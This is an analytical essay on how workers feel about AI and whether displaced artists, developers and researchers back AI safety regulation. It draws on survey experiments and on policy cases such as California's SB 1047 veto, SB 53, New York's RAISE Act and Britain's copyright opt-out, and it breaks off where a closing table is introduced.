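Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell by 11%, so an engineer in the Web Summit survey overstated the decline by writing that "no entry level developers are being hired".

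Seniority is harder to interpret. Early-career employees were the most likely to feel destabilised by AI (27%), but they were also among the more optimistic about their careers. Willingness to recommend the field, on a scale from −100 to +100, was lowest among senior and staff-level employees without management duties (−49) and higher among vice-presidents (−23) and founders (−5). These differences could reflect power as much as experience, since a staff engineer may have worked for as many years as a vice-president but have much less say over how a team uses AI.

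Surveys of workers also miss young people who couldn't get hired, the group that the payroll data show to be worst affected. Segal and Rachitsky excluded people without jobs from their analysis, so the young people in their sample had all found work, which may be why they are fairly optimistic.

### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks the explanations by the strength of the evidence that they shape how people feel about AI and their work, not by the size of their effects. Experience with the tools comes first because a trial tested it directly, but it may matter less than status for someone who has used AI for three years.

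| Explanation | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early experience with the tools | Randomised trial | One company, three weeks, an old tool |
| 2. Loss of ownership | Experiments on several kinds of work | They measured feelings about the work, not about AI |
| 3. Status and identity | Large survey, strong link | Predictor overlaps with the outcome |
| 4. Pressure from managers | Workers' own accounts | Hostile workers may notice pressure more |
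| 5. Fear for income | Layoff worry goes with career pessimism | Almost unrelated to AI taking over tasks |
| 6. Seniority | Differences between job levels | They point in different directions |

The order of status and fear for income as predictors could reverse for people who sell their work piece by piece. Almost all of the evidence in the table comes from salaried employees, and the ADP records exclude freelancers. An illustrator whose client switches to an image generator loses income and status at once, and nobody has run a study that could separate the two effects.

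## Whether threatened workers support safety regulation

An illustrator who loses clients to an image generator has an obvious reason to want the government to act, but may not want the rules proposed by people who worry about AI disasters, such as independent audits of the most powerful models. Experiments suggest that people who feel threatened by new technology lean more towards slowing it down than towards compensation, though the effects are mostly small and some studies find none. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the general public, and hardly any of it covers specific safety rules.

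### Rules that protect workers and rules that prevent disasters

Safety regulation and regulation that protects workers can have entirely different effects. An image generator could pass every safety test and still put illustrators out of work, and a company could pay every artist whose pictures it trained on and still release a model that helps people build weapons. Some policies serve both purposes, as the table shows, though its entries are judgements about likely effects.

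| Policy | What it does for a threatened worker | What it does against serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for training data | Brings in money, if the fee is worth having | Very little |
| Retraining or a basic income | Softens the loss of a job | Nothing |
| Tax on automation | Makes replacing people more expensive | Very little |
| Disclosure of training data | Lets artists find out whether a company used their work | Helps inspectors look for dangerous material |
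| Required testing and audits | Very little, unless they delay a release | Can catch dangers before release |
| Slower development | Delays competition from better models | Gives more time to find and fix problems |

Support for slower development is therefore hard to interpret, because people could want it for either reason.

### Reasons to expect support, and reasons not to

Workers threatened by AI may support any regulation that slows AI down. Safety testing costs money and takes time, so it could delay the next image generator even if it is meant to prevent harms other than job loss. People who have lost work to AI may also distrust the companies that make it, and so be more likely to believe warnings about disasters.

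Threatened workers may want only consent, pay and job protection. A safety test that delays a model by three months would postpone the competition an illustrator faces by that long, while a consent rule could let them refuse the use of their work. Workers with little time to campaign would sensibly spend it on the consent rule. A safety law could even hurt them if clients were more comfortable using AI systems that had passed an audit.

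Some workers may also see safety rules as company marketing. A company that warns that its product could threaten humanity is also advertising the product's power, and a large company can afford audits that would bankrupt a small rival. Some experts seem to share this suspicion, judging by the researchers in the University College London survey who named hype as their main worry.

AI researchers have a different conflict of interest. Most of them could lose a lot from limits on AI, but those who work on safety would gain standing from laws that require their expertise.

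These arguments lead to different predictions. If threatened workers support anything that slows AI, telling them that their jobs are at risk should raise their support for both audits and payment. If they want only protection, it should raise their support for payment but not for audits. If they suspect that calls for audits are marketing, their support for audits should fall when they learn that AI companies favour audits.

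### Telling people that their job is at risk

The usual test is a survey experiment, in which randomly chosen respondents read that technology threatens jobs before everyone says which policies they support.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments for a paper called "No Rage Against the Machines" to test whether Americans who blame trade and immigration for lost jobs would change their minds on learning that automation was the bigger threat. They didn't, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The information also failed to raise support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption, according to *No rage against machines* (2019), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The results are weak evidence about support for safety rules, since Zhang asked about globalisation and help for workers. They also predate AI systems that can write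 and draw on request.

Zhang later ran a similar experiment about AI with Anil Menon. They told some of 2,440 American adults that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and told a control group nothing. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the warnings, taken together, made people more concerned about unemployment but did not change their support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. The predicted date made little difference.

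This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. If the four groups were equal in size and about half of people supported a policy, the margin of error for comparing everyone who read a warning with the control group would be about 4.6 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a three-point rise. The experiment also took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog, when 2026 may have sounded too soon to believe.

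Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether news about technology's effects on work changes support for regulating AI. Some respondents read about effects on routine, repetitive work, some read about effects on white-collar work, and a placebo group read neither. Heinrich and Witko expected the news to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose type of job it described. On average, the news had only a modest effect, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, in the way the researchers had predicted.

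Developers might also react strongly to such a warning, since they know a lot about technology. But this is a guess, because members of the public who know a lot about technology may not use it for a living or like it as much as developers do. The study asked about AI regulation in general, so it doesn't separate support for safety rules from support for rules that protect workers.

In the experiment closest to craft displacement, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task they perform most often. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiment in one sentence, without giving the direction or size of the effect, though an increase is the natural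 reading. Watching a machine do one's own work is much more vivid than reading a forecast, which may explain why the videos changed policy views and Menon and Zhang's forecast dates didn't.

Battiston and colleagues tested political messages instead of personal threats. In late 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly gave some of them a fictitious political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

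All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies, by similar amounts. A feeling of threat therefore can't fully explain the increase, and simply thinking about AI for a few minutes may be enough to cause it. The pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers, so some readers may have been agreeing with a politician's proposal rather than reacting to the danger.

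In the same experiment, almost 43% of respondents said they intended to sign a petition about AI on Change.org, but only around 3% signed one. An illustrator who supports an audit law in a survey may likewise do nothing to help pass one.

### Slowing technology or paying for the damage

Several studies suggest that people who feel threatened by technology want to slow it down more than they want compensation. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) studied workers in Spain and distinguished compensation from "protectionist" policies, which try to prevent technological change. On average, workers liked new technology and had little interest in slowing it. Those who were concerned about it were more supportive of slowing innovation, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation.

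Borwein and others found something similar in a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians (*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*). People who thought AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. The survey shows only that these views go together, and an existing dislike of technology companies could explain both.

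The evidence on compensation is mixed. *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) gave American workers information about how likely they were to lose their jobs, and found that fear of automation affects preferences for redistribution and intentions to join a union. Unions can also protect workers by bargaining over craft and control as well as pay. Hollywood-style agreements on how studios may use AI would suit workers who don't expect much from government.

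Differences in the information people received may explain some of the disagreement. Being told one's own chance of losing a job is more alarming than reading a national forecast. In other studies, the choice of comparison group affects what the results can show. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) found that information about automation's benefits made people in four countries judge a company's decision to automate as fairer, but did not change which policies they supported. However, all of the roughly 8,000 participants read about a company automating, so the study can't show whether that threat had already changed their views.

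Policy views can also change without any sense of threat. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia studied 1,041 British adults and had some of them use generative AI. Those who did became more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy, but no more worried about their own jobs. Perhaps they saw how capable the tool was and worried about other people's jobs. A developer who loves a coding agent could support help for displaced workers for the same reason.

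The experiments fit the "any brake" argument better than the idea that threatened people only want money, but none of them shows that this preference extends to safety rules. Limits on automation and a tax on robots are protective rules. A general question about AI regulation covers both protective and safety rules, and no participant had to choose between an audit and a payment.

### Perceived risk and trust among the public

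Non-experimental surveys can show which members of the public support regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. After adjusting for factors such as age, education and country, people who saw AI as a risk to society scored about 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. The gap between people with high and low education was about as large.

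Occupation made no significant difference to support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worries about jobs are widely shared across groups. But they sorted everyone into four broad categories, such as manual workers and professionals or managers. An illustrator losing clients could be in the same category as a dentist, so the study could miss a strong effect among artists. Support also rose with income, the opposite of what one would expect if insecure workers were the main supporters of regulation.

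The same survey included an experiment in which people chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had a randomly chosen aim, either protecting "people's safety against AI harms" or strengthening innovation. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. In the questions about AI at work, people who expected AI to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly than people who expected to benefit.

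This is the closest thing to direct evidence that threatened workers support safety regulation, but the word "safety" is ambiguous. Respondents had just read about the risks of AI at work, so some probably took it to include job security, and the regulation they preferred could have been meant to protect jobs.

Another weakness of perceived risk as an explanation is that it overlaps with support for regulation. Someone who says that AI is a danger to society is already close to saying that it needs regulating, much as tech workers who called themselves "diminished" had partly answered the question about their careers. The link between perceived risk and support for regulation is real, but it doesn't show where the sense of danger came from, which could be a lost commission, a news story or a film.

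Evidence on trust is less consistent. In the 2023 American data behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, people who trusted the government were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some kinds of it, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to want restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither kind of trust was significantly associated with agreement that AI requires regulation. The two studies asked different questions in different countries. Agreeing that AI needs some rules may take much less trust in government than supporting a ban.

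According to the American study, artists who distrust AI companies should be more inclined to support regulating them. But if they think the companies wrote the safety rules, the same distrust could turn them against the rules. Asking artists about trust in general can't show which reaction they have.

People who expect AI to take their job may also not feel threatened by it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analysed a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. People who thought AI was more likely to replace their job were slightly less negative about its effect on their country's politics. Among people who valued work mainly for its status and expected AI to replace their job, 54% thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for the pay.

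Jacobs found a backlash among people who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry, and it was stronger among those who valued their work for its purpose, community or status than among those who valued it for the pay. This fits what artists and programmers have said about losing their craft. Losing one job is bearable if people can move to another firm, but an illustrator can't escape a decline in all illustration by changing clients.

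However, the five political outcomes in Jacobs' analysis did not include support for regulating AI. One of them, voting for populist parties, showed no clear link with expecting to lose one's job to AI. A strong reaction to lost status could therefore take many forms, including simple pessimism.

*Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reports that more than two-thirds of workers in Britain worry about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses, and that there is strong support for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining. The figures come from King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the start of a tracker that could eventually show whether worry and support rise together.

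### What artists, developers and researchers have asked for

Artists clearly want protection. Nearly all respondents supported consent in the British survey of illustrators and disclosure in the Japanese one. Only disclosure could also serve safety, and the artists presumably had copyright in mind.

The surveys of developers mostly concern tools, so they reveal little about their views on policy. A developer who dislikes AI-generated code might want better tools rather than a law. None of the results described so far for developers or artists comes from a question about required testing, audits or incident reports. Such a poll may exist, but artists' strong views on consent don't show what they think about safety regulation.

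AI researchers have answered more questions about policy. They are much less insistent than illustrators on consent for training data. Self-interest probably explains little of this difference, because researchers in industry, whose employers would have to seek consent, were only four points apart from academics. However, academics also need data.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked about AI systems that might have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel things from their own point of view. The table gives the share of each group that held each view.

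| View | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should start implementing safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should regulate now | 41% | 66% |
| Disagree that governments should never regulate | 78% | 70% |
| Developers should never build such systems | 17% | 41% |
| Disagree with a government ban | 66% | 41% |

Researchers were evenly split on regulating now, with 40% agreeing and 40% disagreeing. Each person rated seven of fourteen statements, chosen at random, so about 290 researchers and 410 members of the public rated each one. The 25-point gap between the two groups is still far too large to be due to chance.

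Researchers and the public disagree mostly about when to regulate. Among researchers, 78% rejected never regulating but only 41% wanted to regulate now, so over a third seem open to regulating later. The corresponding gap among the public is only four points. Researchers may see less urgency, since their median estimate of the chance that such systems already existed was 1%, compared with 5% for the public.

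The 41% comes from a question about regulating conscious machines, so it doesn't measure AI researchers' support for safety regulation in general. Someone could think it silly to regulate conscious machines in 2024 and still want strict audits of chatbots. The question about safeguards was broader in that it didn't specify which risks they should address, but it concerned what developers should do, not what the law should require.

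Other evidence on researchers is mixed. The survey that Sandle reported and the employees' call in *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that many want to slow AI down, or at least to be able to. They would have much to lose from a slowdown, so having status that depends on AI progress doesn't stop everyone from supporting limits, though it may discourage some.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared a small elite (people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job) with people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, but their preference for government over company control was 8.6 points stronger. Most AI researchers at large companies would belong to this elite. If they resemble the rest of it, they may accept government control of AI but want it to leave room for innovation.

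Arguments about cost may matter more to researchers and developers than to other people. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* surveyed the public in six countries in 2024 and found that, in most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support for it more than other arguments moved opinion. A developer who relies on a coding agent can easily imagine drawbacks such as a better model arriving six months late, but an illustrator might support regulation mainly because of that delay.

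### The missing study

None of these studies measured both displacement and support for safety regulation in the same developers, artists or researchers. A survey that did so would need to separate lost income, craft and standing. It could ask how much paid work people had lost, how much of the skilled part of their job AI now did, and whether clients or colleagues respected their skill less. Randomly sampling from professional associations' membership lists would be better than an open invitation, though it would miss nonmembers.

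The policy questions should describe concrete rules. One set could cover audits before release, reports of serious incidents and liability for disasters. Another could cover consent, payment and limits on replacing staff. Respondents should also rate a rule unrelated to AI, such as stricter bank inspections, because some people like regulation of any kind. They should then choose between packages, including one with strong audits but no payment to artists and another with payment but no audits.

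The same survey could include an experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would watch an AI system do the main task of their own job, while the rest would watch it do something unrelated. Both groups would be thinking about AI, which avoids the problem with Battiston and colleagues' statements. Some respondents in each group would also learn that large AI companies support the audit rule. If this lowered their support for the rule, it would show that the suspicion that safety rules are marketing has a measurable effect.

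Such a survey would need a lot of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the share who support the rule. If *p* is 50% and *d* is 5 points, *n* is about 1,570, or more than 3,100 people for each occupation. The British illustrators' survey, with 549 respondents, could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points, which is larger than any effect of a warning on support for intervention in Battiston and colleagues' experiment.

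The researchers could also question the same people again a year later and check whether support for audits had risen more among those who had lost clients than among those who had kept their work. This comparison wouldn't isolate the cause as well as the experiment, because the people who lost clients might differ in other ways, but it would test the effect of a real loss, which a short video can only suggest.

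## Whether practitioners' views predict what governments do

There are too few cases to show that a community's opinion predicts policy, and in most of them something else, such as lobbying or famous supporters, explains the outcome about as well as opinion does. British creators helped defeat a government plan on AI training in 2026. In 2024, AI researchers argued on both sides of a Californian safety bill, which the governor vetoed.

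### What counts as a prediction

Practitioners' opinions predict a government's decision only if they were recorded before it, since people may adjust their views to what has already happened. Using those opinions must also give a more accurate forecast than a simple guess that ignores them.

Suppose that four bills in five fail. Someone who always predicts failure will be right 80% of the time, so a community's opinion is useful as a forecast only if it is right more often than that.

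Practitioners' views can be informative about which bills pass without improving a yes-or-no forecast. Suppose illustrators support 40 of 100 bills and oppose the other 60, and that 16 of the bills they support and 4 of the bills they oppose pass. Forecasting that a bill will pass whenever illustrators support it gets 16 + 56 = 72 bills right, while always forecasting failure gets 80 right. This is true even though the bills they support pass 40% of the time and the ones they oppose only 7% of the time. Forecasting from their support is more accurate than always forecasting failure only if more than half of the bills they support pass.

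Real failure rates for AI bills can be even higher. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that state legislators introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023 and enacted 14 that year. Predicting that every bill would fail would have been right about 93% of the time, or a little less if some passed later.

The right guess also depends on how far a bill has got. Governors sign most bills that reach them, so the simple guess for a bill on a governor's desk is that the governor will sign it.

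### Whose preferences become law

Predicting a law is easier than showing who caused it. The best-known attempt to show who causes laws is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who concluded that economic elites and interest groups shape American policy. In a reply to critics, quoted by Election Law Blog, they wrote that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does".

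The study drew on Gilens' records of 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. Gilens used opinion polls to estimate what share of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles supported each proposal, then checked whether it became law within four years. These groups mostly want the same things. Support at the 50th and 90th percentiles correlated at 0.94, so when a popular policy passes, it is hard to tell which group influenced lawmakers. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, questions whether Gilens and Page could separate each group's independent influence.

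*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, counts how often each group got its way in the same data. Majorities of middle-income people and the rich agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that could easily be chance. Policies that the rich wanted and the middle didn't were adopted 37% of the time, compared with 26% for policies that the middle wanted and the rich didn't. Most of the disputed policies failed whichever group favored them.

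Gilens dealt with the overlap by keeping only policies where the groups' support differed by more than ten points. In the newest criticism, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that this step can hide real influence. Suppose lawmakers give equal weight to the views of rich and poor, so that a policy's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support. If 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich support one policy, and the shares are reversed for another, both have a 50% chance of passing. An analyst who looked only at disputed policies would see that 40 points more support among the poor didn't improve a policy's chances, and would wrongly conclude that the poor have no influence.

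The same analyst would also conclude that the rich have no influence, but Gilens found that they do. Enns says that, at any given level of support, policies the rich like more than the poor do are more likely to pass, but doubts that this amounts to a political advantage. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), replied that this pattern "sounds pretty close" to what people already took Gilens to mean.

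I think Gelman has the stronger argument in that exchange, but Enns makes another point that is hard to dispute. The "rich" in this research are families on about $155,000 a year, such as two schoolteachers in California. A couple with one well-paid software engineer could qualify, but the owners of AI companies are far above that line, and the data can't show how much influence those owners have. Enns also finds that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for the positions of organised business and other interest groups.

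None of these studies compares occupations, but the same problem arises with practitioners, whose views can overlap with the public's. Nearly all British illustrators want AI companies to ask permission before training on their work, as do a little under half of the members of the public who have a view. If a government required permission, it would be hard to tell which group had persuaded it.

### A divided profession and a veto in California

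Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers. The California legislature passed it in August 2024.

Prominent researchers had stated their views on the bill well before the governor decided. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would harm open-source development, in which programmers share models for anyone to use and modify. According to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, Li thought a required "kill switch" would make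 developers reluctant to build on models that might disappear, and that academics would suffer most. Bengio (2024) replied to Li directly and said he had enormous respect for her work but disagreed with her about the bill.

AI researchers and companies were divided over California's AI bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but Hinton and Bengio supported the bill while LeCun opposed it. Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, also opposed it, according to Fortune (2024). Academics from seven University of California campuses, with students and postdoctoral researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement calling the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported the bill,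 according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), although OpenAI opposed it.

Open letters like these have an advantage over many surveys because they are dated and concern a specific bill. But, as with the later call in *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatures can't show what most AI company employees thought. All four professors who wrote in favour of SB 1047 also later signed Hinton, Bengio and colleagues' letter about another Californian bill, *The Merits of SB 813*, so treating the two letters as separate evidence of expert opinion would count the same four people twice.

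The bill's sponsors also listed more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, as supporters, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. This is one of the few signs that creative workers will support safety regulation that doesn't protect their copyright. It is only modest evidence, because people in Hollywood who signed a letter about AI in 2024 may have welcomed any law that restrained AI companies.

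Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether an AI system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. These objections differ somewhat from Li's. Taken at face value, they support a bill that covers more systems, which Li would have liked even less.

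The views of Li's side predicted the veto and those of Hinton's side did not, but there was no obvious reason beforehand to trust one side's views over the other's as a forecast.

Other explanations are possible. Big technology companies and investors fought the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, a former House Speaker from Newsom's own party, publicly opposed it. Tech Policy Press describes opposition from Pelosi and other federal politicians as hurting the bill's chances. Public opinion doesn't seem to have been decisive, since the sponsors cited a poll showing 77% support among California voters. But polls that campaigners cite tend to use wording that favors their side, and few voters can have known what was in the bill.

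### What passed afterwards

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend rules based on evidence. Its leaders included Li, according to the office of California state senator Scott Wiener, who had written the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended that the state require transparency from developers and protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to put this advice into practice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

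SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the measures they take to prevent catastrophes. KQED covered its signing under the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener's office says the law writes companies' existing voluntary commitments into law, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower" than SB 1047. The state Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called it a positive step.

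The experts may have shaped the law's details without changing Newsom's main decision. The California Governor's Office (2025) credited their report when announcing the law, but Newsom had chosen to convene them and had already said what kind of evidence the next bill should rest on. The companies' support is also hard to separate from the experts', because both resulted from a bill that asked for less.

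The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 1047, which failed, and SB 53, which became law, so organised business can't block every such law. Bengio and colleagues had argued for SB 1047 on the grounds that companies had already promised to do what it required, so that argument didn't settle the outcome either.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they must also register by the day the law takes effect. Hochul has also suggested requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS'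 new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The kill switch was one of the parts of SB 1047 that Li had most disliked two years earlier.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. It is one of three states compared in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. All three require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois law goes furthest by adding annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

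Hinton and Bengio's side lost to a veto in 2024, but three states now have laws that include some of what it wanted. Their opinion would count as a wrong prediction at the time of the veto but as at least half right in late 2026. A fair test has to set the deadline in advance, as Gilens did with four years. The three laws also shouldn't count as three separate successes, because legislators borrow from each other's bills.

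### British creators and the opt-out

In December 2024 the British government consulted on a change to copyright law. Its preferred option would have let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. Creators objected that this shifted the burden from developers to them. A photographer with 20,000 pictures online would have to find a way to opt out for each one, and opting out would not affect the copies that companies already had.

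Musicians, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, fought the opt-out plan. On 18 March 2026 the responsible minister announced that the opt-out was no longer the government's preferred option, a clear win for creators, who had been unusually united. The survey of illustrators in which 98% wanted permission also dates from 2026 and may not have preceded the announcement, so it doesn't count as a prediction. The campaign is better evidence, because the musicians objected publicly long before the government backed down.

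Since then, creators have got much less of what they asked for. In a letter of 13 October 2026 (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), the committee chair Caroline Dinenage wrote that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take, and asked which minister was now in charge of the subject. She also asked about a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content and about a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face) that the government had promised for summer 2026.

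Disclosure of training data has stalled at a similar point. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asks for a legal duty on developers to disclose which copyright works they used. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of a review. The petition had 10,463 signatures, about a tenth of what it needed for Parliament to consider a debate. That seems low for a demand that nearly all the artists in the Japanese survey supported, but it fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that few of the people who say they will sign a petition do so.

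The courts may decide some of these questions first. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but the High Court rejected its claim that Stability had infringed its copyright in Britain. The case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but a ruling will leave some questions unanswered, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

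Creators' views predicted what the government did on the opt-out, but so far not on disclosure or payment. This may be because stopping the opt-out required no action from ministers, while disclosure needs a new law. Branham and colleagues found the same imbalance in American policy, where blocking a proposal was much easier than passing one, which favours communities that want to keep the law as it is.

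A victory of this kind may also be limited to one country. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports a leaked Australian plan for a similar opt-out, seven months after Britain dropped its own. Australian illustrators are unlikely to feel very differently from British ones, so something other than their opinion must explain why the two governments were moving in opposite directions.

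### Writers who could strike

American film and television writers instead went on strike through their union, the Writers Guild of America. The strike began on 2 May 2023 and lasted almost five months. AI was one of several issues, alongside pay and the number of writers on each show.

According to the union's summary of the agreement that ended the strike, the contract doesn't count what AI produces as writing or rewriting a script, so a studio can't use a chatbot's draft to reduce a writer's credit or fee. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell writers if any material they are given was generated by AI. About 99% of the members who voted approved the deal.

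The writers' contract was between a union and employers, so it doesn't show that governments listen to practitioners. It shows what a united occupation can get from employers who lose money every day they refuse. The writers worked for a few large employers that bargained together, and a strike could stop work on most scripted shows at once. A freelance illustrator might have thirty clients, most of whom could find someone else the same day, and no common employer to strike against.

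The writers' agreement didn't settle whether companies could train AI on their scripts, and the union only reserved the right to argue that they couldn't. British creators are still waiting for an answer to the same question, which suggests that limits on training are harder to win than limits on how an employer uses a tool. Studios may also hope to be paid for that training, since they own most scripts.

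### A strong opinion that governments ignored

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Such weapons select and attack targets on their own. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed the letter. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, machine-learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed fellow researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. That question was about researchers' work rather than a government ban, but the letter and the survey both suggest an unusually strong consensus for this field.

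Governments started discussing these weapons at the United Nations in 2014, a year before the letter, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a treaty banning them. The main talks work by consensus, so any military power that wants such weapons can block a ban.

A simple guess that nothing would happen was right here, and a forecast based on researchers' opinions would have been badly wrong. Researchers know a good deal about whether such weapons will work reliably, but reliability isn't a defence ministry's main worry when it expects a rival to build them. Signing a letter also requires no sacrifice, and armed forces could usually find other engineers.

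### What policymakers think

Practitioners might influence policy indirectly, by changing what officials believe. Two surveys show some of those beliefs, though neither traces where they came from.

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials in American counties, towns and cities, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so a change in the mix of parties can't fully explain the overall rise. Officials were evenly split on AI's long-term effects in 2022, but in 2023, 55% expected them to be negative and 22% positive.

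ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is the obvious explanation. It affected developers, artists and the public in the same months. If officials and practitioners had both become more worried and a law had followed, practitioners' opinion would seem to have predicted the law even if no official had read anything practitioners wrote.

About 76% of the officials thought retraining would be beneficial, and 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Only 24% thought a universal basic income would be beneficial, and 58% disagreed. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which might give experts or lobbyists more influence.

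These officials don't write state or national laws, and 57% thought it unlikely that their own governments would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. By 2023 most of the Republican officials supported regulation, yet all three frontier laws described above came from states with Democratic governors. The party in power would have predicted those laws better than the officials' general support for regulation.

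In the second survey, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 people in American national security between 30 April and 15 July 2026, including retired generals, former White House staff and people still in government. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most expected AI with something like general human ability within a few years. Over half put the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, "at or above" the level they found acceptable. That includes people who put the risk exactly at the acceptable level, so the result doesn't show that most thought it too high.

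About 70% of the security officials said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was surprised that agreement was higher than in conversations with people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. This is only one expert's impression, but if it is right, security officials worry more than technical practitioners do, so they can't simply be repeating what practitioners tell them. They may have seen classified evidence, or their work may have trained them to think about attackers.

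The beliefs of these 111 people probably matter more to national policy than those of any forum of programmers, though the group isn't a random sample of decision-makers. Nobody has yet checked whether their beliefs predict what the government does.

### Weighing the explanations

The table sets out the cases. The last column gives the most plausible rival to practitioners' opinion, and the judgements about unity are rough.

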